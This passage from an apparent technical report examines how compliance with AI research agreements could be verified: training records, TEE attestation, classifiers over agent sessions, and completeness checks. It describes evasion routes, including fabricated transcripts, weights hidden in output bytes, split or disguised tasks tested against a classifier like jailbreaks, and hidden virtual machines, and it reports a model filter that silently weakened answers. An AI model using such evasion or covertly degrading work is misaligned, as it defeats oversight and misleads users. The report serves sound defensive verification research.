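An operator who wanted to hide the sweep could change most of these rows by starting from the chat model, training on support messages and keeping the weights of the best run. The code in `update.py` is harder to hide, although the operator could move it into a library and still write "AdamW" in the configuration. The pattern across the runs is also hard to hide, since 24 runs share their data and seeds while the optimizer changes. A large number of runs proves little by itself, because a careful engineer might also try three learning rates for a routine fine-tune. The verifier needs both the code and records that it can compare with each other.

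### What the record contains

The recorder commits to each item with a salted hash and links the commitments in a chain, as with an agent's session. It can commit to the first six items below before training starts.

| Item | What the verifier cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | That the declared data produced the model's abilities |
| Script and library versions | Which optimizer, loss function and architecture the run used |
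| Full configuration | How long the run lasted, and how it differed from other runs |
| Dataset digest and order | Which data the model saw, and what a repeat of the run should produce |
| Random seeds | That random starting weights were really random, or that two runs differ by more than chance |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and reward code | Which behavior the training encouraged |
| Intermediate checkpoints | That any part of the run was genuine, without repeating the whole run |
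| Final weights | Which model came out, and where it is in use |

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, describes a developer who trains on private data first and then on the trust's data. A record that began with the second stage would be accurate but misleading. If a run starts from trained weights, its record should therefore point to the record of the run that produced them, and so on back to a run that started from random weights.

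In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a set of coding problems, and reward code scores the attempts. These attempts become the training data, and because the model produces them during the run, nobody can commit to them in advance. The recorder has to add each batch of attempts and scores to the chain before the framework uses it to update the weights.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model partway through training. It must include the optimizer's stored values, because training cannot resume properly without them. The AdamW optimizer stores two numbers for each weight, in addition to the weight itself. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes 70 billion × 12 bytes = 840 GB, so 20 checkpoints need almost 17 TB. The verifier receives only the hashes, but the operator must keep the files for later checks.

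### Shavit's training transcripts

The idea of such a record comes largely from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Shavit's training transcript consists of the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints.

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a hash.
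2. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips.
3. For each hash, the operator supplies the transcript of the run that produced it.
4. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the listed data, and checks that the result is close to the later one.
5. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier checks whether its data and settings follow the rules.

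At first, the operator hands over only hashes of the transcript. Steps 4 and 5 run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside network connection.

A toy model with a single weight w shows what re-running can catch. Each training item d moves the weight halfway toward d:

new w = w + (d − w) / 2

The weight starts at 0, and the operator saves a checkpoint after every two items.

| Segment | Starting weight | Data | Ending weight |
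|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8, 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6, 2 | 3.5 |

The verifier can check segment 2 without repeating segment 1. The verifier starts at 4, trains on 6 and 2, and gets 5 and then 3.5. If the operator had secretly trained on a third item, 10, the real model would have ended at 6.75, and the re-run would not match.

But the operator can invent data to fit the result. Starting from 4, the items 6 and 8.5 lead to exactly 6.75, so a false transcript listing them would pass. Shavit started from proof-of-learning, an earlier method for proving ownership of a model. Other researchers had already defeated its original version with fabricated transcripts. Shavit suggested that operators commit to their data before training, when they cannot yet know the weights they would have to explain. However, he left a secure method as an open problem and saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment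 to reinforcement learning.

### Proof of training data

A few months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a set of tests for false transcripts. To prevent the operator from inventing data, they derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the training items and r is a number that the operator chooses, so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. The seed s determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. In the toy example, the false transcript worked because the operator could put 8.5 last. Under this rule, adding 8.5 to the dataset changes the seed, which changes the starting weight and reshuffles the items.

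Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues look for suspicious segments with a cheaper test. A model performs unusually well on text it has just seen. They define the memorization of an item d by a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

If the transcript is genuine, M is on average highest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing d. The verifier can test this by running the model on about 1% of the data. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints.

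The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| False claim | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs, joined to look like one | A jump in the weights, and no memorization of data from before the join |
| Made-up checkpoints between two real ones | No peak in memorization after the segments they supposedly trained on |
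| Hidden extra data in one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch on re-running |
| Data that the model never saw | Too many items with little or no memorization |

In the hidden-data test, the extra data was either 50% more text of the same kind or an additional 5% of computer code. The memorization test missed both because the verifier cannot test items it does not know about. The less compute-intensive tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting re-running segments.

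Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of hidden data in a few segments. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, and the verifier needs to see the data, code and weights. The first limitation matters less for the optimizer sweep, because a different optimizer affects every step, while hidden data may affect only a few. If the operator claims to have used AdamW but used a substantially different optimizer, re-running almost any segment should reveal this, provided the difference in results exceeds hardware rounding errors.

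### False records made with code

The tests above assume that the training code is legitimate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. Re-running this code gives a perfect match even though no training takes place. They think the randomness and memorization tests might still catch it, but recommend checking the code as well.

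One of their checks requires the code to have the structure of ordinary training:

gᵢ = gradient of L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here f is the model, Xᵢ is a batch of data, L is the loss function, and the gradient shows how small changes in the weights would affect the loss. The function u turns gradients into a change in the weights. The verifier runs each function separately, so u cannot read the data and copy weights from it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to fewer than 10,000 characters of Python.

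They propose this as protection against cheating, but it would also help with the two runs from one image. The function u is the optimizer, so the operator would have to submit each new optimizer as a separate piece of code, and the verifier could compare its hash with a list of hashes of standard optimizers. This would not help with other kinds of research, such as work on loss functions or architectures, because the agent can change L or f and leave u alone.

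### Checking secret weights inside a TEE

Many companies would refuse to show a verifier their weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a secret model. Large models and the data structures used to train them do not fit into one TEE's memory, so AFTUNE trains on ordinary hardware and checks samples afterwards.

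During training, the company saves the values that pass between groups of layers, and every few steps it also saves the weights and optimizer values. It sends hashes of this data to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random, each covering a few layers over a few steps. A TEE on an ordinary CPU recomputes these blocks and reports whether the results match the saved values, allowing for rounding differences. The weights never reach the customer. Zero-knowledge proofs could also keep the weights secret, but the paper cites one such system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

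If a fraction q of the blocks is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the blocks are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one block in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 0.6%. In tests on several open models, AFTUNE added little overhead during training. However, it assumes that the customer supplied the data and settings and so knows what they should be. The verifier of the declared data center would learn only that the run followed the recorded settings, which could describe an optimizer sweep.

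### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips sign workload certificates, which state how the chips produced each result. For example, a certificate could state that a model came from particular code and data, or that a text came from a particular model and prompt.

1. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
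2. Attested system software checks the declaration against the code and the data the chips actually process.
3. The software signs a certificate, or signs a log that the verifier can examine later inside a TEE or on a trusted cluster.

The second step is necessary because outputs can be misleading. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output. A job declared as a weather simulation, for example, could produce a table of temperatures, each stored in eight bytes. The last two bytes of each number affect only meaningless decimal places, so they could hold a 16-bit weight. A table of a billion temperatures, 8 GB in size, could hide a model with a billion weights. Inputs can be misleading too, and a job can generate its own training data without reading any.

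Research results can be much smaller than a model. A job needs to leak only two bits to report which of four optimizers performed best. Inspecting outputs therefore cannot rule out an optimizer experiment, so the system software has to examine the work inside the machine. A limited open-source version of these certificates exists, but finding weights and data that an operator has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

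### Dataset digests and dataset properties

A dataset's digest shows whether two runs used the same data, but not what the data are like. If an agreement allowed at most 10% synthetic text (text written by AI models) in a training set, the verifier would need evidence that the data met this limit, ideally without reading them.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) introduced this idea to machine learning and relied mainly on cryptographic protocols between the two parties. *Laminator* (2024) used a TEE instead. As in an attestable audit of a model, a measured program signs the result together with a hash of the data. The verifier then compares that hash with the training record. *Laminator* requires the whole computation to stay inside one small TEE, which is impractical for large language models.

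*PAL*M* extends the approach to a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. The training data stay on an untrusted disk because they can take up a lot of space (the Pile, a common training set, takes up more than 800 GB). Because the disk is untrusted, the program must hash each record as it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so an ordinary chain of hashes would end in a different value each time.

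*PAL*M* instead uses a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on the order of the records. In a toy version, the program adds the records' hashes and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Records with hashes 12, 45 and 30 give 87 in any order. If the operator alters the second record so that its hash becomes 46, the result is 88. If the program reads the first record twice, the result is 2. Real multiset hashes make it infeasible to find a different collection with the same hash. Because the hash leaves out the order, the record of the training run has to specify it separately, for example by including the seed.

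The tests showed less than 11% overhead for common operations, including fine-tuning and evaluation. A formal analysis found that the protocol met its security goals under the stated assumptions. It is less clear how to extend the protocol to a large cluster, where only some GPUs handle the training data. O'Gara and colleagues list dataset verification in such systems as an open question.

An attested property is also only as accurate as the program that measures it. If the program counts labels such as "synthetic", the operator can mislabel the text. If it uses a classifier, the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of synthetic text and 5% of human text. For a dataset that is 10% synthetic, it would report

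0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%

The verifier can correct for known error rates, but an operator could write synthetic text that the classifier tends to miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask the operator where a sample of the data came from. The operator could point to the sample's position in an old public dataset or, for synthetic text, supply the program that generated it.

### Small experiments

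Most proposals for verifying training concern large runs. Shavit excludes small-scale training and suggests exempting some chips for small research projects, because keeping records would burden them too much. Baker and colleagues consider uses of thousands of chips over several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that even fairly small data centers may need monitoring, because several could jointly carry out a large run.

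Research on training methods depends heavily on small runs. Suppose each run in the optimizer sweep uses 8 GPUs for 6 hours, or 2 GPU-days. All 24 runs then take 48 GPU-days, or 0.016% of a month's capacity on 10,000 GPUs. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the sweep uses about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 24,000 times as many as the sweep uses.

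Shavit's memory snapshots would probably miss a single run of this size too. In his example, each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, so a run of 2 GPU-days produces an average of 0.2 snapshots. Even if inspectors read every chip, there is about an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) that the run leaves no snapshot.

An agreement on AI research needs records of all training runs, whatever their size. Small runs are easier to record in some ways. Many fit on a single protected server, so the measured recorder can follow the whole run, and the verifier can repeat all of it instead of a sample. Repeating one run in every hundred would add about 1% to the cost. The verifier should group runs that share code or data before judging their size, because an operator could otherwise split a large project into runs that each look trivial.

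The smallest experiments don't need a GPU or a training framework. An agent can train a tiny network on an ordinary CPU in a few minutes, with the same code editor and command line it uses to repair a website. Such an experiment would appear only among the tool calls in the agent's session record.

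## Judging whether recorded work is restricted research

Suppose the operator of the declared data center has honestly recorded every session and training run and kept all the texts. The commitments make any later change to those texts detectable, but they don't classify them, so someone or something still has to read the texts and decide whether the agreement allows the work.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements often do not address this decision. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns how an operator could prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work, and excludes the question of whether the declared work follows the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions but does not define which research should be restricted.

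With a full record, the verifier has three main options. A classifier can check every session for restricted research inside a TEE and release only the result. Inspectors can read a sample of sessions. Or the agreement can permit only models too weak for restricted research, in which case the hash of the weights provides most of the evidence the verifier needs.

### A classifier inside the TEE

A classifier could make this judgment inside the examining program described in the section on session records, so no inspector would see a customer's text. IFP, a US think tank, describes a similar idea called "AI inspectors" in an August 2026 report. A trusted AI system would examine sensitive information, give the shortest useful answer, such as that nobody breached the agreement, and then wipe its memory. IFP adds that no AI verification technology, including this one, is mature, and that by some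 optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on these technologies.

AI companies already run classifiers on their own traffic to find prohibited uses, so Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list. Scher expects it to be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the classifier reads everything. Attestation helps with that proof. A research classifier could replace the content filter in the proof-of-guardrail system of Jin and colleagues.

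Their tests give a rough idea of the added time and expense. On Amazon's protected machines, screening an item with the filter Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and generating a response took 25% to 38% longer. Each attestation report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The protected machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 instead of $0.0104, mainly because it had to hold the whole system in memory. That ratio is relative to a very small machine and wouldn't apply to GPU servers.

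Llama Guard 3 itself ran on an outside service, so the report identified the program that requested the verdict but not the weights that produced it. In the declared data center, the classifier would have to run inside the TEE, and the report would have to cover its weights too.

Proving that a guardrail ran does not prove safety, so Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails that have done well in public benchmarks and simulated attacks. The value of a verdict to the verifier likewise depends on the classifier's error rates.

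Scher also warns that governments could misuse such mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. Measuring the classifier offers some protection, because retraining it to look for something else would change its hash.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the data center handles a million sessions, of which 1,000 are restricted research. The classifier catches 90% of the restricted sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones.

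0.9 × 1,000 = 900 true alarms

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false alarms

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are real, although the classifier labels about 99% of all sessions correctly. Another 100 restricted sessions raise no alarm. If the million sessions take place in one day and an inspector needs ten minutes per alarm, checking every alarm would take about 227 inspectors working eight hours each.

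The share of real alarms depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| Restricted sessions caught | Permitted sessions wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 900 | 300 | 75% |
| 54% | 11% | 540 | 109,890 | 0.5% |

The last row uses Llama Guard 3's error rates from experiments by Jin and colleagues. In their test, 59% of its alarms were correct, but the reported rates imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe. If only one session in a thousand involved restricted research, the same error rates would produce about 200 false alarms for every true one. Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content, so a classifier built to detect AI research could do better or worse.

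A slower, more careful model could read only the flagged sessions. If it also caught 90% and wrongly flagged 1%, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, 810 true and about 100 false alarms would remain. But both models would probably make mistakes on the same sessions, such as routine maintenance of training code. The verifier should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look further, not as evidence of a violation.

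### Anthropic's filter for AI development

In June 2026, Anthropic began screening requests to its model Claude Fable 5 for a kind of AI development. The measures would limit the model's effectiveness on "frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips, according to the system card released with the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic was concerned about accelerating other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

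At first, users received weakened answers without being told, and researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized, promised to make the restriction visible, and warned of more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A revision note dated June 11 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions the initial version of these safeguards.

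Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further estimate that this traffic would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If the 0.03% estimate is right, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above that, which corresponds to the third row of the table. But a filter that flags very little will also have a low false-alarm rate, and the estimate doesn't show how much AI development went undetected.

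The episode makes it plausible that a large company can screen all its traffic for AI development, but Scher's "small difficulty" looks somewhat optimistic. A false alarm also does more harm under an international agreement, because an inspector from a rival state might read the source code of the declared data center's customer, while an Anthropic customer gets a weaker answer.

### Reading a sample

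Unlike a fixed classifier, inspectors can ask the operator why an agent ran a certain test, trace a saved note to an earlier session, and examine the rest of a suspicious project.

The formula for AFTUNE's random checks of training blocks also applies to sampling recorded sessions. If 1,000 sessions in a million are restricted, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 are restricted, the chance falls to 3%.

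The verifier can improve these odds by sampling where research is most likely. Suppose the operator's own staff account for 50,000 sessions, including all 1,000 restricted ones. A sample of 150 staff sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one restricted session. The operator could respond by giving its researchers a customer account, so the verifier would have to keep sampling customer sessions too.

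These figures depend on inspectors recognizing restricted research when they read it. A long session can contain more text than most novels, so inspectors would also need software to find the relevant parts.

Two of Scher's other mechanisms would make recorded sessions easier to judge. Organizations could register their research plans in advance, so inspectors could compare a session with the plan instead of guessing its purpose. Scher notes that a violation would then occur either because the verifying body made a mistake or because the organization evaded registration, which is a flagrant offense in itself. Permanent auditors could also work inside the organization, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. They would learn which teams exist and what those teams are supposed to be doing, which is hard to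 tell from prompts alone.

### Permitting only weak models

The agreement could avoid most of the reading by permitting only models that cannot do restricted research. The verifier would compare the weights hash from each server with those of approved models, and could leave customers' texts unread. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) presents this as the alternative to detecting prohibited workloads once models can automate AI research.

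It is hard to prove that a model is too weak. Developers can filter its training data, try to remove knowledge afterwards, train it to refuse, or test it, but Scher thinks none of these methods is currently robust. Scher's example of a rule would limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research. The testers would also have to try fine-tuning the model to bring out hidden abilities. Scher concedes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own.

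An attested audit can prove how secret weights scored on a test, but not that the model performed as well as it could. Ability also depends on how the operator uses the weights. Barnett points out that some models become more capable when they run for longer, so the agreement might have to limit computation per task as well as the choice of model.

The list could also exclude the most useful products. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. Drafters of an agreement who took such results seriously would have to leave similar models off the list. The operator might then lose most of its coding customers, because writing billing systems takes the same programming skill as writing training code.

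A compromise is to apply the classifier only to strong models and let weak ones run without content checks. Suppose weak models can handle 800,000 of the million sessions, and all 1,000 restricted sessions are among the other 200,000. At the original error rates, the classifier would raise 900 true alarms and 1,990 false ones, so about 31% of alarms would be real instead of 8%.

### Split and disguised tasks

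An operator could divide the optimizer project into sessions that each look ordinary. One agent tries to store running averages in less memory, another writes a function with given inputs and outputs, and another draws a chart from a table of numbers. A classifier that reads one session at a time may pass all of them, and an inspector who opens only one session may pass it too.

Judging whole projects, using the saved notes and shared files that link their sessions, would be better than judging sessions separately. Suppose a restricted project takes 200 sessions, and the classifier flags 5% of them but 1% of permitted sessions. The restricted project then produces 10 alarms on average, while a permitted project of the same size produces 2. A verifier that investigates every project with at least six alarms will investigate about 94% of the restricted projects and 1.6% of the permitted ones.

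This calculation assumes that alarms are independent, which is too favorable. A permitted project that maintains training code could cause the same false alarm in session after session. The operator could also spread a restricted project over several customer accounts to hide the links between its sessions.

Splitting up a task can also defeat a list of weak models, because several models that each handle an easy part may together complete work that none could do alone. Tests for the list should therefore run the models together, with the tools and instructions a capable operator would give them.

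Researchers could also disguise the work, for instance by calling a language model a "demand forecaster" in every prompt and file. This wouldn't affect a check against a list of approved models, but it could fool a classifier. Scher compares such disguises to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If the operator has a copy of the classifier, it can test disguises privately until one works.

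To prevent this, the verifier could supply classifier weights that the operator never sees. The operator would still review the surrounding program to make sure that only the verdict leaves the TEE. The program would have to encrypt the verdicts so that only the verifier could read them, since the operator could otherwise use them to learn which disguises succeed.

The commitments also let the verifier recheck old sessions. The operator cannot rewrite them, so the verifier can run an improved classifier on everything from the storage period. A disguise therefore has to get past later classifiers as well as the current one.

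### Code for products and research

Some restricted work can pass as ordinary work without being disguised. For example, a faster optimizer might lower the cost of training a shop's sales forecasting model and also improve a language model. If the agent's instructions mention only the sales forecast, neither a classifier nor an inspector can tell from the text how the operator will use the optimizer.

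The parties could instead base the rule on something visible in the record, such as whether the agent tested its code on a language model. Scher also proposes checking for new methods when they are used. Operators would submit the code of training runs on monitored clusters, and reviewers, possibly automated, would look for relevant methods that were not already known. This check is meant to catch people who do restricted research on a small hidden cluster and later need a large monitored one to train a model.

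The same check would help with an optimizer developed in the declared data center. The finished optimizer has to appear in the code of any run that uses it, however the operator split or disguised the project. A reviewer can compare that code with known methods, which is easier than working out the purpose of a session. But by then the research has already happened. The check also misses training in hidden data centers, as Scher acknowledges.

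Training data can contain research results too, since better data can improve a model as much as a better algorithm. Scher suggests logging the data and checking them against the restrictions, but thinks current methods of proving which data a run used are not ready for practical use. It is also unclear what counts as a prohibited improvement. Scher suggests, among other options, limiting how much AI-generated text the data contain, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. If a model in the declared data center wrote the text, the verifier could search the recorded outputs for it and learn which model that was. For text from elsewhere, the verifier would still need a detector, which would sometimes be wrong.

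### Disputed definitions

Better classifiers can't settle a dispute over what the agreement forbids. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI R&D" for everything from choosing ideas and designing experiments to running them and analyzing the results, and includes research on safety and security. IFP wants any slowdown to move people and computing power from the riskiest automated research toward safety work and new applications. An agent that studies how to make models safer would be doing restricted research under a definition based on Chan and colleagues, but its operator might deserve encouragement under a rule based on IFP's proposal.

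Critics of Anthropic's filter also disagreed about its scope. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the stated target was narrower than all AI research and development. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complaining that people working on Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. The optimizer agent is another unclear case, because a new optimizer could become part of a pretraining pipeline or remain a small academic experiment.

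Before training a classifier, the parties could each label the same few thousand example sessions and compare the results. If 20,000 of the million sessions involve training code and the parties' experts disagree about 10% of them, 2,000 sessions are disputed, twice the number of restricted ones in the earlier example. The classifier's output for those sessions would depend on which party's labels were used to train it. The agreement could add a third category, for work that needs permission in advance, and put most of the disputed cases there. Scher's source agreement similarly distinguishes controlled research, which inspectors monitor, from banned research.

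### Power use and compute shares

Software could classify jobs without reading any session, using their power draw or memory traffic, but these signals are crude. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Nobody has systematically tested the more detailed classifiers against operators who imitate other workloads. The checkout agent and the optimizer agent are even harder to tell apart this way because they run the same model on the same kind of server.

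Totals for the whole data center may be more informative. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and service to customers. Internal inference includes the company's own coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than service to customers, the company may be automating more of its research. For example, if customers use 6,000 of the declared data center's GPUs throughout the year while internal inference rises from 1,000 to 2,000, growth in sales would not explain the rise.

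Other things could, such as a more efficient model for customers or a new internal support system. Companies also sort their work differently, and Chan and colleagues suggest a classifier to label jobs and internal agent logs. They warn that outsiders may have trouble verifying figures companies collect about themselves. Attested session records would make the totals harder to falsify, but an operator could still label its researchers' sessions as customer traffic.

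A second measure is the share of research spending that goes to computing:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

If a company spends $60 million on computing for research and $40 million on salaries and everything else, computing's share of the total is 60%. If it then replaces $20 million of salaries with computing, the share rises to 80%. Larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste would also raise it. Chan and colleagues note that many of their measures, presumably including this one, reveal automation only after it has happened.

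Both measures work better for large changes than for single projects. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than 8 H100 GPUs provide. Eight GPUs are 0.08% of the declared data center, far too few to notice in a quarterly total.

IFP asks companies to publish a more specific figure, the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to computing power used for human-designed ones. The declared data center's operator could calculate this ratio from its records if every training run were linked to the session or employee that started it. But an employee could start a run that an agent had designed, so the verifier would also have to compare the run's code with the agents' recorded outputs.

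## Checking that no runs are missing from the record

An operator can avoid every check on recorded work by not recording the work. The verifier therefore also needs to establish completeness, meaning that every run on the declared hardware appears in the record, and attestation alone does little to help with this.

### A second virtual machine on the same server

An attestation report describes one virtual machine at one moment. As Gloria Z points out, the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server, with a different model and no logging. The TEE isolates the two machines from each other, so the measured software in the first cannot detect the second, and the first machine's report is the same whether or not the second exists.

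The operator could also run the two machines one after the other. Suppose the verifier requests a report from every server at noon each day. An operator who runs the approved image from 11:00 to 13:00 and something else for the other 22 hours would pass every time with genuine reports. Random request times make this riskier for the operator. The measured server could also sign a log entry every minute, so that a shutdown would leave a gap. But these entries would show only that the approved machine was running, not that it had all of the server's GPUs.

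Gloria Z gives an example of how much a small gap matters. She wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty on AI development, but she writes in her own name. If 10,000 GPUs each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operator hides 1% of them, the hidden share performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

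and reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft, after

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

She rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. Chips rarely sustain their peak speed, and at 40% of peak the run would take about 290 days. Research needs much less compute. The optimizer sweep took 48 GPU-days, so 100 hidden GPUs could finish it in about half a day and repeat it about 240 times in 116 days.

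### What random checks can find

If a share f of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, as with AFTUNE's training blocks. At f = 0.1%, 3,000 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one, whether there are a million records or a billion.

Sampling the records can't reveal a missing run, because the run isn't on the list the verifier draws from. Suppose the operator has recorded a million runs truthfully and hidden another 10,000. Then f is zero, and the verifier will find nothing, however many records it checks.

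The verifier could instead sample something that the operator cannot leave out, such as moments on particular chips. It might ask what GPU 4,312 was doing at 3:07 on Tuesday. If the operator hides 1% of GPU time, 300 such questions have a 95% chance of hitting a hidden moment. But the operator can claim that the GPU was serving customers, so the verifier needs evidence of the chip's activity that the operator did not write, such as the memory snapshots that Shavit proposed. It also has to make sure that the operator has not declared made-up work to account for the hidden time.

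### Repeating a recorded run

A verifier can expose invented work by repeating a recorded run on a machine it trusts and comparing the results. However, repeats of a genuine run often differ slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

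A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the server processes together (the batch size). A different order can change the result slightly, which can change one token, and every later token depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

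Most of this variation is predictable, according to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. On rented NVIDIA GPUs with standard inference software, repeated runs gave identical numbers down to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the compressed format the server used
- the way the server divided the model among GPUs
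- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

The operator also has to record the sampling settings and the random seed. Only the batch size changes as the server runs, so the operator records it as one whole number per step. If the server reads new prompts and generates text in the same step, the record must also include the length and stage of each request.

The exception was a kind of addition in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in one routine for models with integer weights, and switching routines removed the problem.

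The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary CPU. For one part of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each per day would take about three server CPUs without the imitation. Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to take at least ten times as many.

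Other tests found that repeated runs sometimes differ. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) studied models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs were identical, but changing the batch size on a GPU shifted values by up to about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ with 16-bit numbers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched token for token. The verifier should therefore test each server setup before treating a mismatch as a sign of cheating.

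Exact recomputation can sometimes reveal a missing run. If the operator adds an undeclared request to a batch, the larger batch may change the rounding in the declared requests' computations. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size did not affect how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek-V4's, gives the same result for every batch size. This makes recomputation easier but removes the rounding differences that could reveal an undeclared request, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results do depend on batch size. Undeclared work in a separate virtual machine would not cause these differences.

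### Distinguishing rounding from a different model

When the verifier cannot reproduce the exact conditions, it has to tolerate small differences without accepting a different model. Karvonen and colleagues do this by using the same random numbers as the server.

1. The server gives every possible next token a score, adds random noise generated from a recorded seed, and picks the token with the highest total.
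2. The verifier runs the approved model on the recorded text and adds the same noise.
3. For each token, the verifier measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total.

In symbols, with ℓ for a token's score, g for its noise, T for the temperature (the amount of randomness) and t for the recorded token, the gap is

gap = max(ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T gₜ)

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.31 for "the", 5.30 for "a" and 2.10 for "cat". If the server recorded "a", the gap from the highest total is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it recorded "cat", the gap is 3.21, and the server almost certainly used a different model, seed or setting. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

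When an honest run was repeated, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the server secretly used a 4-bit version of the model, 300 tokens were enough to separate honest from dishonest samples almost perfectly. Two tokens were enough if the server also saved a compressed copy of the model's internal values, although those values do not show that the server chose its tokens honestly. Detecting that the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits was harder, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different GPU types, the standard test on one model could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

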